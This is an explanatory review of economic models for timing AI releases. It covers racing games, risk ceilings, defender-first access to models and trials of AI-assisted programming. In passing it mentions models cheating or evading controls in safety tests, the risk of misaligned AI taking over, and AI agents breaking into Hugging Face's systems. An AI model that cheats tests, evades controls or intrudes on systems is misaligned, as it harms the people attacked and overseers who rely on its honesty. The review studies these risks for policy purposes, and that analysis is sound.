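In another invented example, a developer is deciding whether to let people download a model's weights. There is an 80% chance that the download is harmless and brings $100 million of benefits, $20 million of it in the first month, and a 20% chance that it does $300 million of net harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of $20 million. If a month of testing would reveal for certain whether the download is harmful, waiting is worth 80% of the remaining $80 million, or $64 million. The difference of $44 million is the option value, which depends on the developer getting information and being able to act on it. If the month would reveal nothing,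 waiting reduces the expected value to $4 million.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which many sectors adopt a new technology while society learns how dangerous it is. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. If the damage would be large and in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The gains grow faster, but so does the potential damage if the technology turns out to be harmful and firms cannot easily abandon it. In the abstract of their 2023 working paper, they gave this result without requiring the damage to be large, so the published claim is narrower.

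Firms that do not pay for all the damage they cause will not choose the best pattern of adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every sector helps, but is generally not enough. For frontier AI, this finding favours different adoption rules for power stations and advertising agencies over a single release date for everyone.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption about learning. Both approaches update the planner's beliefs in the same way. Let μ be the planner's initial probability that AI is harmful, and let q be the chance that a harmful AI would reveal itself within a given period. If the period passes without bad news, the probability falls to

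μ(1 − q) / [μ(1 − q) + (1 − μ)]

Suppose AI is harmful with probability μ, and that if it is harmful, the harm will be discovered with probability q. If no harm is discovered, the probability that AI is harmful falls. For example, if μ is 40% and q is 50%, it falls to 25%. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that q depends only on time, as if researchers could find the harm in a laboratory. In Gans's model, q equals the share of the economy that adopts AI, so a planner who keeps AI out of use learns nothing about whether it is harmful.

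Gans's model has two periods. Take a benefit of 1 per period, damage of 2 if AI is harmful, and a second period that counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI only if μ is below 50%. Now suppose that full use reveals the truth and that firms can stop using AI if the news is bad. Adopting everywhere at once is worth

(1 − 2μ) + 0.9(1 − μ)

which is positive as long as μ is below about 66%. (The draft prints the general form of this threshold with a sign error, but the line before it is correct.) A planner who thinks there is a 60% chance that AI is harmful should therefore adopt it anyway, to find out.

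If firms cannot stop, the planner has to be more careful. With μ at 40%, the best first-period adoption drops from 100% to about 78%. But learning still encourages a planner who is slightly pessimistic. With μ at 52%, the planner would adopt nothing if there were no chance to learn, and about 46% if there were. Gans summarises how learning changes the best rate of early adoption:

| How society learns | Firms can stop using AI | Firms cannot stop |
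|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster for some pessimists |
| With time, in the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Laboratory tests work well when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with many medicines and building materials. Gans thinks they work less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, a test might show that a chatbot makes it harder to grade students' work, but not what schools would do once everyone had a personal tutor.

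The case for learning by doing weakens as the possible damage grows, and extinction would leave no one to learn from it. If the damage were 1,000 times the benefit instead of twice, the chance to learn would raise the acceptable probability of harm only from 0.1% to 0.19%.

Gans's assumption that q equals the share of adopters also understates how useful small trials often are. A staged release with 10 million conversations will almost certainly produce a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, even if its users are a tiny part of the market. But a harm that appears only when a whole profession relies on AI may stay hidden until adoption is wide.

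### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning, from scaling up and from waiting, in one model. At each date, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it cannot scale back down. Scaling up may lock in a dangerous technology, while waiting postpones the gains.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator who wants to steer the firm but does not know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. The regulator does know that the firm leans towards risk, either because other people bear part of the harm or because the firm captures an outsized share of the gains. They look for the policy with the best worst-case result across everything the firm might know and want.

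Their answer is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses the information it has so far to work out how far it would scale the technology if the choice were its own, and sets the cap at that level. The firm may choose any level up to the cap. As new information arrives, the regulator raises the cap or leaves it unchanged.

If the firm knew nothing the regulator didn't, the regulator could do no better than follow its own preferred path. The proof then shows that a better-informed firm can only improve on this result. If the firm stays below the cap, it must have a reason, such as private bad news or a wish to keep its options open. Since the firm is less cautious than society, a reason good enough for the firm is good enough for society too. The regulator therefore doesn't need to find out what the firm knows.

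Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of the policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive limit is one the regulator would always want to keep once the firm had started. Firms have less reason to hold out for a rule change when the regulator has no motive to make one. An adaptive version of Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period would lengthen after alarming test results and shorten after reassuring ones.

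The model can also include safety research, which gives a bad technology some chance of becoming good over time. That chance may be smaller once the technology is widely used. Waiting then gives people time both to learn about the danger and to reduce it.

The result assumes that the firm never wants to move too slowly. A cap cannot speed up a developer that holds back because it captures too few of the benefits. The proof also doesn't specify how high the cap should be. A regulator with poor information will set it at the wrong level, even if no other policy has a better guarantee.

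### Risk per year and risk per step of progress

A delay can increase the total danger if the world is already dangerous. Goff (2025) distinguishes between state risks and transition risks. A state risk, such as the chance of nuclear war in any given year, applies for as long as society stays at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing a new technology and disappears once the technology is established.

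Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that much earlier work assumes that halting technological progress is perfectly safe. If an existing technology is dangerous, progress can reduce the risk by producing a remedy sooner. Progress also makes society richer, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Greater wealth reduces risk in this way only if the government spends the money on safety.

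To model state risk, suppose society must complete a fixed number of steps before it is safe, and let r be the number of steps it completes each year.

total state risk ≈ risk per year × number of steps / r

If society moves twice as fast, it spends half as long in danger, which halves the total risk. The yearly risk may still rise in the short run, because society reaches the dangerous steps earlier.

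Total transition risk depends on how the risk of each step changes with speed. If each step carries the same risk at any speed, going faster brings the risk forward without changing the total. But if the yearly risk is convex in the pace of experiments, meaning that doubling the pace more than doubles the risk, faster progress raises the total. *Strategy* (2026) quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion that the safest growth rate may then have an upper limit, but remains above zero as long as there is any state risk.

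Suppose a process has 50 steps, taken at a rate of r steps a year. If the state risk is 0.2% a year and the transition risk is 0.05% × r per step, the total risk is roughly 10%/r + 2.5% × r. This comes to 12.5% at one step a year, 10% at two, and 12.5% at four. The total is lowest at two steps a year, and moving faster or slower raises it.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner made their argument about a sector-neutral acceleration, in which every kind of technology speeds up together. Releasing a frontier model early may not be sector-neutral, because it can speed up attackers more than defenders. Delaying a release adds state risk only to the extent that the new model would have reduced that risk. For example, if today's technology carries a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe and the new model would eliminate it, a six-week delay adds about 0.012 percentage points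 of risk.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs a constant background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence, a risk that falls as safety research advances. According to Bostrom's summary, it is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

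Bostrom replaces the background risk of catastrophe with the ordinary risk of dying, and counts only the interests of people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, it would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to roughly 40 years.

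Waiting may be better still. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the danger. Bostrom's solution amounts to launching when the danger has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining danger each year, the planner launches at a risk of about 19%. If it removes half each year, the planner holds out for about 3%. The resulting waits are not very long. For an initial risk of 20%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these:

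| Share of remaining danger removed each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months |

Very slow safety work makes waiting pointless, and very fast work soon finishes the job. The longest waits lie in between.

In other versions, the best delay is 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. It rises to 11.3 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, and drops to 6.7 years if life after the launch would also be twice as good.

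In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates development time from the pause before full deployment. Safety work goes fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it and use it to help them. In many cases, the best plan is to develop quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. If safety tests are available, the planner should launch sooner after passes and later after failures instead of fixing a date in advance. Amodei and Lifland want nearly the reverse, since they concentrate on slowing development. Bostrom's plan works only if the developer can safely contain the finished system during the pause.

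No frontier model on sale in 2026 comes close to preventing most deaths. If one did, delaying it by six weeks would lead to millions of avoidable deaths, since about 170,000 people die every day.

Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the models do not by themselves support any policy, and he leaves out future generations, whose loss would count heavily against taking the risk. A footnote also allows the risk in the simplest model to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 90% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would count as worthwhile in the model, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140.

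### Why an adopting firm may hold back

A firm that buys AI faces a smaller version of the same problem. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) asks how widely a firm should use AI when more capable systems need more access to be useful. An attacker can do far more damage by taking over an agent that can read customer records and make payments than by taking over an assistant that only drafts emails.

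The firm chooses α, how widely it deploys AI, and d, how much it spends on security. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the AI's capability and μ is how well the firm has reorganised its work to use it. The α²/2 is the rising cost of integrating AI into more of the business. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, and λαθ is the damage from one. The firm's controls determine λ, which is high if an intruder who gets into one system can easily reach the others. When security spending is worthwhile, the best level of deployment works out as

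α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Greater capability therefore makes each use of AI more valuable, but it also raises the cost of breaches and of defending against them. If λ is above 1 and θ is below λ, the second effect is larger, so the firm should deploy less as AI improves.

When μ is 3 and λ is 2.25, the best deployment is 2 at a capability of 1, falls to 1.75 at a capability of 2.25, and returns to 2 only at a capability of 4. Profit follows the same path, so a firm whose model has a capability of 1 would do better to keep it than to buy one twice as capable. If the firm improves its controls until λ is 1, its best deployment rises to 3, 3.25 and 4 at those three capabilities. Better controls let the firm use more AI and make it worthwhile to expand deployment as the technology improves.

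The reversal depends on the link between capability and access. A firm can weaken or break that link by giving each AI agent only the data and powers its task requires. But Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. The reversal requires more capable agents to get more access, which the survey does not establish. The model also has a single period, so it shows how widely a firm should use AI rather than how many months it should wait. It still gives firms with weak controls a reason to delay an upgrade while they fix those controls. That reason is stronger for society than for the firm when breaches also hurt customers or suppliers.

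### Inputs nobody has measured

The models use numbers that their authors had to assume. Jones calls the 1% and 2% extinction risks "completely made up". Small changes in some of these numbers reverse the advice.

| Unmeasured input | Assumption | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly extinction risk from using AI | 1% or 2%, in Jones | With γ = 1, run AI for 40 years or not at all |
| Curvature of utility | 1, 2 or 3, in Jones | With a 1% yearly risk, run AI for 40, 4.5 or 2.4 years |
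| Effect of AI on the death rate | None, or a cut by half, in Jones | With γ = 2, accept a one-off risk of 4.9% or 29% |
| Share of remaining danger that a year of safety work removes | 0% to 99%, in Bostrom | With a 20% initial risk, wait between zero and 2.6 years |
| Chance that using AI reveals a harm | Equal to the share of adopters, in Gans | Decides whether a small trial can replace wide use |
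| Damage from a breach, relative to the gains from AI | Above or below 1, in Choi | Decides whether better AI can mean less deployment |

Expert estimates of the extinction risk collected by Growiec and Prettner range from 0%, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most of these estimates are of the total risk from advanced AI, but deciding when to release a particular model requires knowing how much the risk would differ between releasing it today and releasing it in six weeks. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate that difference.

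Curvature is also hard to estimate because economists infer it from the ordinary risks that people take with their money and health, and nobody has observed people choosing between a 55-fold rise in income and the survival of the species. Breach costs, the faults that a trial reveals and the repairs that developers make during a delay all leave records, so researchers could at least replace their guesses about them with data.

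## Models with rival firms and with attackers

The planner in the previous models faced neither rivals nor attackers. A developer that waits may lose customers to a rival, and models that include rivals help explain why developers may release AI systems sooner than they would like. An AI system that helps defenders repair software can also help criminals attack it, so researchers use models that include attackers to study who should get a new system first.

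### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution makes winning harder. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e (for "enmity") measures how much worse losing is than winning.

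Suppose the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can expect (1 − e)s from losing. It could win instead by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile only if that is more than (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

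If e is 0.5, a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. A leader who is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe and still win, so a large enough lead removes the pressure to cut safety.

Extra teams make large leads less likely. If e is 1 and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, the average risk of disaster is 23% with two teams and 45% with five. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. Developers could reduce the danger by making defeat less harmful to the losers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to agreements that the winner will share extraordinary profits, which would lower e.

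The model predicts that developers with long leads take more care than developers with close rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar idea on 338 people, who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing "Safe" or one and a half steps by choosing "Unsafe". Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

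The preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, an opponent's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. Players who were ahead were more cautious if both players had just played safe, but this effect was barely statistically significant and did not hold for those who had just taken a risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risks than that a lead makes them careful. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risks, unlike a disaster that harms everyone.

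### Choosing a release date

A developer can also cut corners by releasing its model before it is ready. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms whose products improve with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first to release gets a fixed share of the market, 70% in the main example, because customers find it hard to switch. If the firms release together, they get half each. Later revenue counts for less, so a firm with no rival would release after 2.4 periods. (The model doesn't specify how long a period is.)

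The table uses Qi's formula to compare that date, 2.4 periods, with an earlier one, 1.5 periods. The whole market is worth 72 to firms that release at 2.4 and 67 to firms that release at 1.5. Each cell gives firm A's payoff, then firm B's.

| | B releases at 1.5 | B releases at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A releases at 1.5 | 33, 33 | 47, 21 |
| A releases at 2.4 | 21, 47 | 36, 36 |

Each firm earns more by releasing at 1.5, whatever the other does. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both therefore release early and get 33, when both could have had 36 by waiting. They would not stop at 1.5 either, because each could then gain by releasing slightly before the other. The undercutting continues until the release time reaches 0.38 periods, when releasing a poor product first earns 21, the same as releasing a good one second.

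Qi also calculates the best date for society, counting the harm that unfinished models do to other people, as 2.64 periods. This is only a little later than the 2.4 that a firm without rivals would choose, so in this example nearly all the haste comes from competition and very little from firms ignoring the harm they cause. A third firm makes the haste worse because the two slower firms must share the remaining 30% of the market. The firms keep undercutting each other until the date falls to 0.17 periods.

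A large lead removes the pressure here too. Suppose A knows that B cannot have anything ready before 2.4 periods. A will be first whichever date it picks, so it waits, because waiting gives it 70% of 72, or 50, while moving early gives it 70% of 67, or 47. But A has to be sure of its lead, because losing the race would leave it with 21.

Qi concludes that both firms will release at 0.38 periods, and cites as confirmation that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models between 12 and 24 November 2025. But if both firms released at 0.38, each would get a payoff of only 15. Either could get 21 by letting the other go first and releasing at 2.4. Under the model's own payoffs, one firm should rush its release and the other should wait, so a cluster of releases counts against the model.

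The payoffs also leave out any damage that a hasty release does to the firm itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries and companies overlook this damage when they treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and that racing is not in their own interest. In the table, a firm gains 11 or 12 by going early. If going early also added more than 12 in expected accident losses, the firm would wait whatever its rival did. Damage to outsiders has no such effect unless courts or regulators make the firm pay.

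Qi claims that compulsory waiting periods backfire because a developer that must freeze its model while a regulator reviews it will submit the model earlier and in a worse state. The formula in the paper does not support this. A fixed wait reduces the payoff from every submission date by the same proportion, so the best date to submit stays the same and the same model comes out later. A developer could still submit too early if something else fixed the launch date, such as a contract with a large customer. Qi favours a minimum standard of quality, which a developer cannot meet by submitting an unfinished model early.

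### Racing to develop the next model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a race over the pace of development instead of release dates. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. During the race, three developers decide how much of their computing power to spend on improving their models. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, so each developer bears only part of the harm from its own haste. Finishing early also improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

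A developer in this race accepts another month's delay only if the month reduces the total hazard (the monthly hazard rates added together) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead helps a developer win the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the minimum reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because delaying everyone equally does not change who wins.

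| Rule | Months from start to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 | 12% |
| A common pace, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| A common pace, with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

These results cannot show how hard real developers are racing, because Gan assumed an 18-month race with a 75% risk and then chose κ to make the three developers race that way. If customers switched easily to the best model, a lead would be worth less. With κ halved, the race takes 29 months and the risk falls to 49%. Records of how many customers stay with a developer after a rival overtakes it would therefore be a good test of the chosen κ.

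The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan does not expect it to slow them down, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Even if all three developers in the model raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because they would then race harder. Slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every developer.

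If all three developers published their research findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would have no incentive to race, and in the model they would slow to the common pace. In practice, developers would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

A government that slows its own AI developers may worry that a foreign rival will overtake them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can guarantee both that the monthly risk of losing control of AI never exceeds a ceiling and that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit is roughly how long a foreign rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The model includes the rival only through this deadline, so the rival does not react to anything the leader does.

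Whether both promises are possible depends on how quickly safety research works:

- With no safety research at all, the most advanced AI in the scenario would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. The ceiling for the three companies together is 0.0492 a month, or a monthly risk of about 5%. The hazard is therefore 57 times the ceiling.
- Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, because 2 multiplied by itself 5.8 times is about 57.
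- If all the computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole reduction would take about 17 months.
- Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows another 12, which gives 30 months in all.

The safety work fits into the time available. But if safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take 34 months, and no plan could keep both promises. The lowest workable productivity is 17.2/30, or 57% of the assumed level. (It is a coincidence that 57 appears twice.)

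That minimum leaves no computing power for development, so a workable plan needs somewhat better research. In Gan's plan, the developer spends the first year entirely on safety. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest still goes to safety research. The plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

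Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all of the value in the first two years, because the developer serves nobody until the thirtieth month. Another version reduces these losses to 4.1% of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value, and also leaves a risk of 8%. In this version, all the computing power goes to safety for the first 7.5 months, and customers then get about 39% of it. However, both promises hold only if safety research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes.

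The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk and the year that a rival would need. It also judged that a system of risk limits would cut the risk to about 40%, and Gan calculated the productivity of safety research from that last figure. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and AI researchers in surveys gave median estimates of 5% to 10%.

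The ceiling also permits a high total risk, which would reach 77% if the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months. The plan's total risk is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

Researchers can't directly observe the chance of losing control of AI, but they can count how often models cheat or evade controls in tests. In Gan's scenario, a year of ordinary safety work is assumed to remove about 64% of all later danger. That assumption would look badly wrong if an extra year of work barely reduced misbehaviour in the next generation of models. It also depends on lessons from today's models protecting later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as AI advances, the plan will work only if safety research is more productive than assumed.

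Slowing development can increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. In that case, limits on research computing that stretch development from 18 months to 30 raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A developer could also find computing power for safety without stopping its service to customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from research on new capabilities. Taking it from customers keeps development on schedule. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during development, and most of the extra safety work happens early, a starting risk of 75% falls to 51%, and one of 25% falls to 14%. These figures depend on the same judgments as the ceiling model.

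Taking computing power for safety from capability research delays better models. It also delays the day when the developer no longer needs that research and can give its computing power to customers. If customers would benefit greatly from that extra power, they lose less by giving up some service now. But when research uses more than about 64% of the total computing power, it is better to take the power for safety from research than from customers. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On that figure, the developer should free computing power for safety by slowing its research, and could keep serving customers with the models it already has.

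### Deadlines for disclosing software flaws

Security researchers had to weigh speed against caution long before AI developers did. If they publish a software flaw immediately, attackers can use it before the maker fixes it. If they keep it secret indefinitely, the maker has little reason to hurry. Landolt and colleagues trace the standard answer to a 2008 paper by Arora, Telang and Xu, in which a coordinator sets a deadline for publication and the maker decides when to release a fix. The best deadline gives the maker enough time to finish the fix without letting it put the work off. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

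Later work made the case for publication less clear. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010) took into account that a repair protects only the people who install it, while publication helps attackers find the flaw. Canann (2019) found that publication helps only if attackers would have struck anyway and enough users install the repair. Rescorla (2005) found no clear statistical evidence that searching for flaws makes software much better, and so questioned whether the search is worthwhile. Evidence that makers repair flaws just as quickly without a deadline would undermine the main argument for a deadline.

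A period of secrecy also works only while attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves. For example, if attackers had a 2% chance of finding it each month, they would have about a 6% chance over a 90-day wait. If AI raised the monthly chance to 30%, the chance over 90 days would be about 66%. Defenders would then need another advantage, which a developer could provide by letting them use its newest model before attackers can.

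### Giving defenders the model first

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues model a developer that chooses how many weeks to give defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and distribute a repair. Users take another nine weeks to install it. Attackers have fewer steps because they need only one working method and don't have to worry about breaking anything.

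The model's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, show why the order of access matters. If both sides have Mythos Preview, attackers can exploit a given flaw after about 7 weeks on average, and defenders distribute a repair after about 10. If attackers have only Opus 4.6, they need about 12 weeks, so the repair usually comes first.

In the full model, when attackers and defenders move from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview at the same time, total damage falls by only 4% and attacks become more frequent. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early reduces damage by 26% compared with simultaneous release. Withholding Mythos Preview from both sides also does worse than giving it to defenders first, because defenders then have no advantage over attackers.

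The 24-week figure is much less certain than the order. Landolt and colleagues could not measure the loss from each week of delay, so they picked a value from the range in which a limited head start is best. At that value, the loss from a 24-week delay is about a third of the damage it prevents. If the weekly loss were three times as large, a 24-week wait would no longer be worthwhile. The best head start also depends on the number of flaws to repair, falling from 24 weeks with two flaws to 12 with one.

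To estimate what each AI model can do, Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, read benchmark results and judge how likely each step was to succeed in a given week. When they varied these estimates within the range of the experts' disagreement, giving defenders a head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. This result is reassuring only if the simulated experts did not share the same mistakes.

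Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview in 2026, so repair records can help test the theoretical model. That model would be wrong if those partners distributed repairs no earlier than they would have with the older AI model, or if attackers exploited the same flaws as early and as often as they would have after a simultaneous release.

### Who a delay slows down

The defender-first result assumes that attackers have nothing better than the previous model until the public release. Commey questions this assumption with a model in which well-funded attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute for a withheld AI model, such as a foreign one. With illustrative figures, attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. After a year, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders have one, so releasing the withheld model then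 would give new abilities to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders.

This does not prove that release is better. Opportunistic criminals, who lack the money and skill to find a substitute, may get their first dangerous tool from a public release. A model may also be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps attackers more because the model is five times as useful to them as it is to defenders.

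For a head start to work, the chosen defenders must finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is

[m/(m + a)] × (1 − e^(−(m + a)T))

where m is the yearly rate at which defenders finish the work, a is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and T is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 for m and 0.95 for a, a six-week head start works 24% of the time and a 24-week head start 58%. Even an unlimited one works only 72% of the time. If defenders are slow (m = 0.5) and attackers are quick (a = 4), a whole year gives only an 11% chance. A developer can therefore gain more by helping defenders to install repairs than by extending the wait.

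Evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Commey cites, suggest that head starts are getting shorter. In July 2026 the leading models with downloadable weights performed about as well in cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A 24-week head start would now be about as long as this gap. The gap is only a rough guide to when attackers catch up, because they also need computers and skilled people to use a downloaded model, and some may steal a closed model sooner.

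Restrictions on a model can slow defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The models' restrictions blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model they ran on their own computers.

Commey compares keeping a model's weights private, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing them, publishing them immediately with safeguards, and publishing them with few restrictions. Each policy is best under some assumptions. Keeping the weights private works best when attackers are slow to find substitutes and opportunistic misuse is severe. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44% and the head start in 31%. These percentages are shares of the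 combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, keeping the weights private was best in 32% of cases, up from 18%.

Commey's worry would be wrong for a given AI model if hospitals and small software teams got a usable substitute for it before well-funded attackers did. To check this, developers and governments would need to record when each group first had a substitute. Commey notes that nobody has yet measured either time.

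## Randomised trials of AI help

Randomised trials can measure how much AI helps people with particular tasks. Researchers assign access to AI at random, so the groups with and without it should otherwise be alike. These trials can also measure risks, such as how much AI helps untrained people do hazardous laboratory work.

### Early trials of writing and programming

The first trials found large gains. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users took 40% less time, and graders gave their work higher marks. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reported that programmers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, wrote a small web server 56% faster than those without it. Field trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company then covered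 nearly 5,000 programmers doing their ordinary jobs and found a smaller gain, about 26% more completed tasks.

These trials are now mainly of historical interest, because Copilot in 2023 suggested lines and functions as a programmer typed, while agents in 2026 can carry out a whole task. The trials also left open whether AI would help experts working on large programs they already knew well.

### Experienced programmers, with and without AI

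*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

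Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data, was 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and still believed afterwards that it had saved 20%. People can evidently be wrong about whether AI helps them, so a company's report of its own gains is weak evidence if it relies on employees' impressions.

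METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits' tasks took 4% less time (interval 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers both results unreliable, mostly because certain programmers and tasks were missing from the data.

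Some programmers refused to join METR's study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others submitted tasks but didn't finish all the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

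In a hypothetical case, a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI shortens eight of them to nine hours and the other two to two hours, so all ten take 76 hours instead of 100, a saving of 24%. If the programmer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 10%. As AI improves, people will hold back more such tasks, and the trial will miss more of the gain.

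But programmers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it saves them much time, since those in the first trial liked tools that were slowing them down. Based on its conversations with participants, METR still thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and it treats its estimates as likely lower bounds on the speedup.

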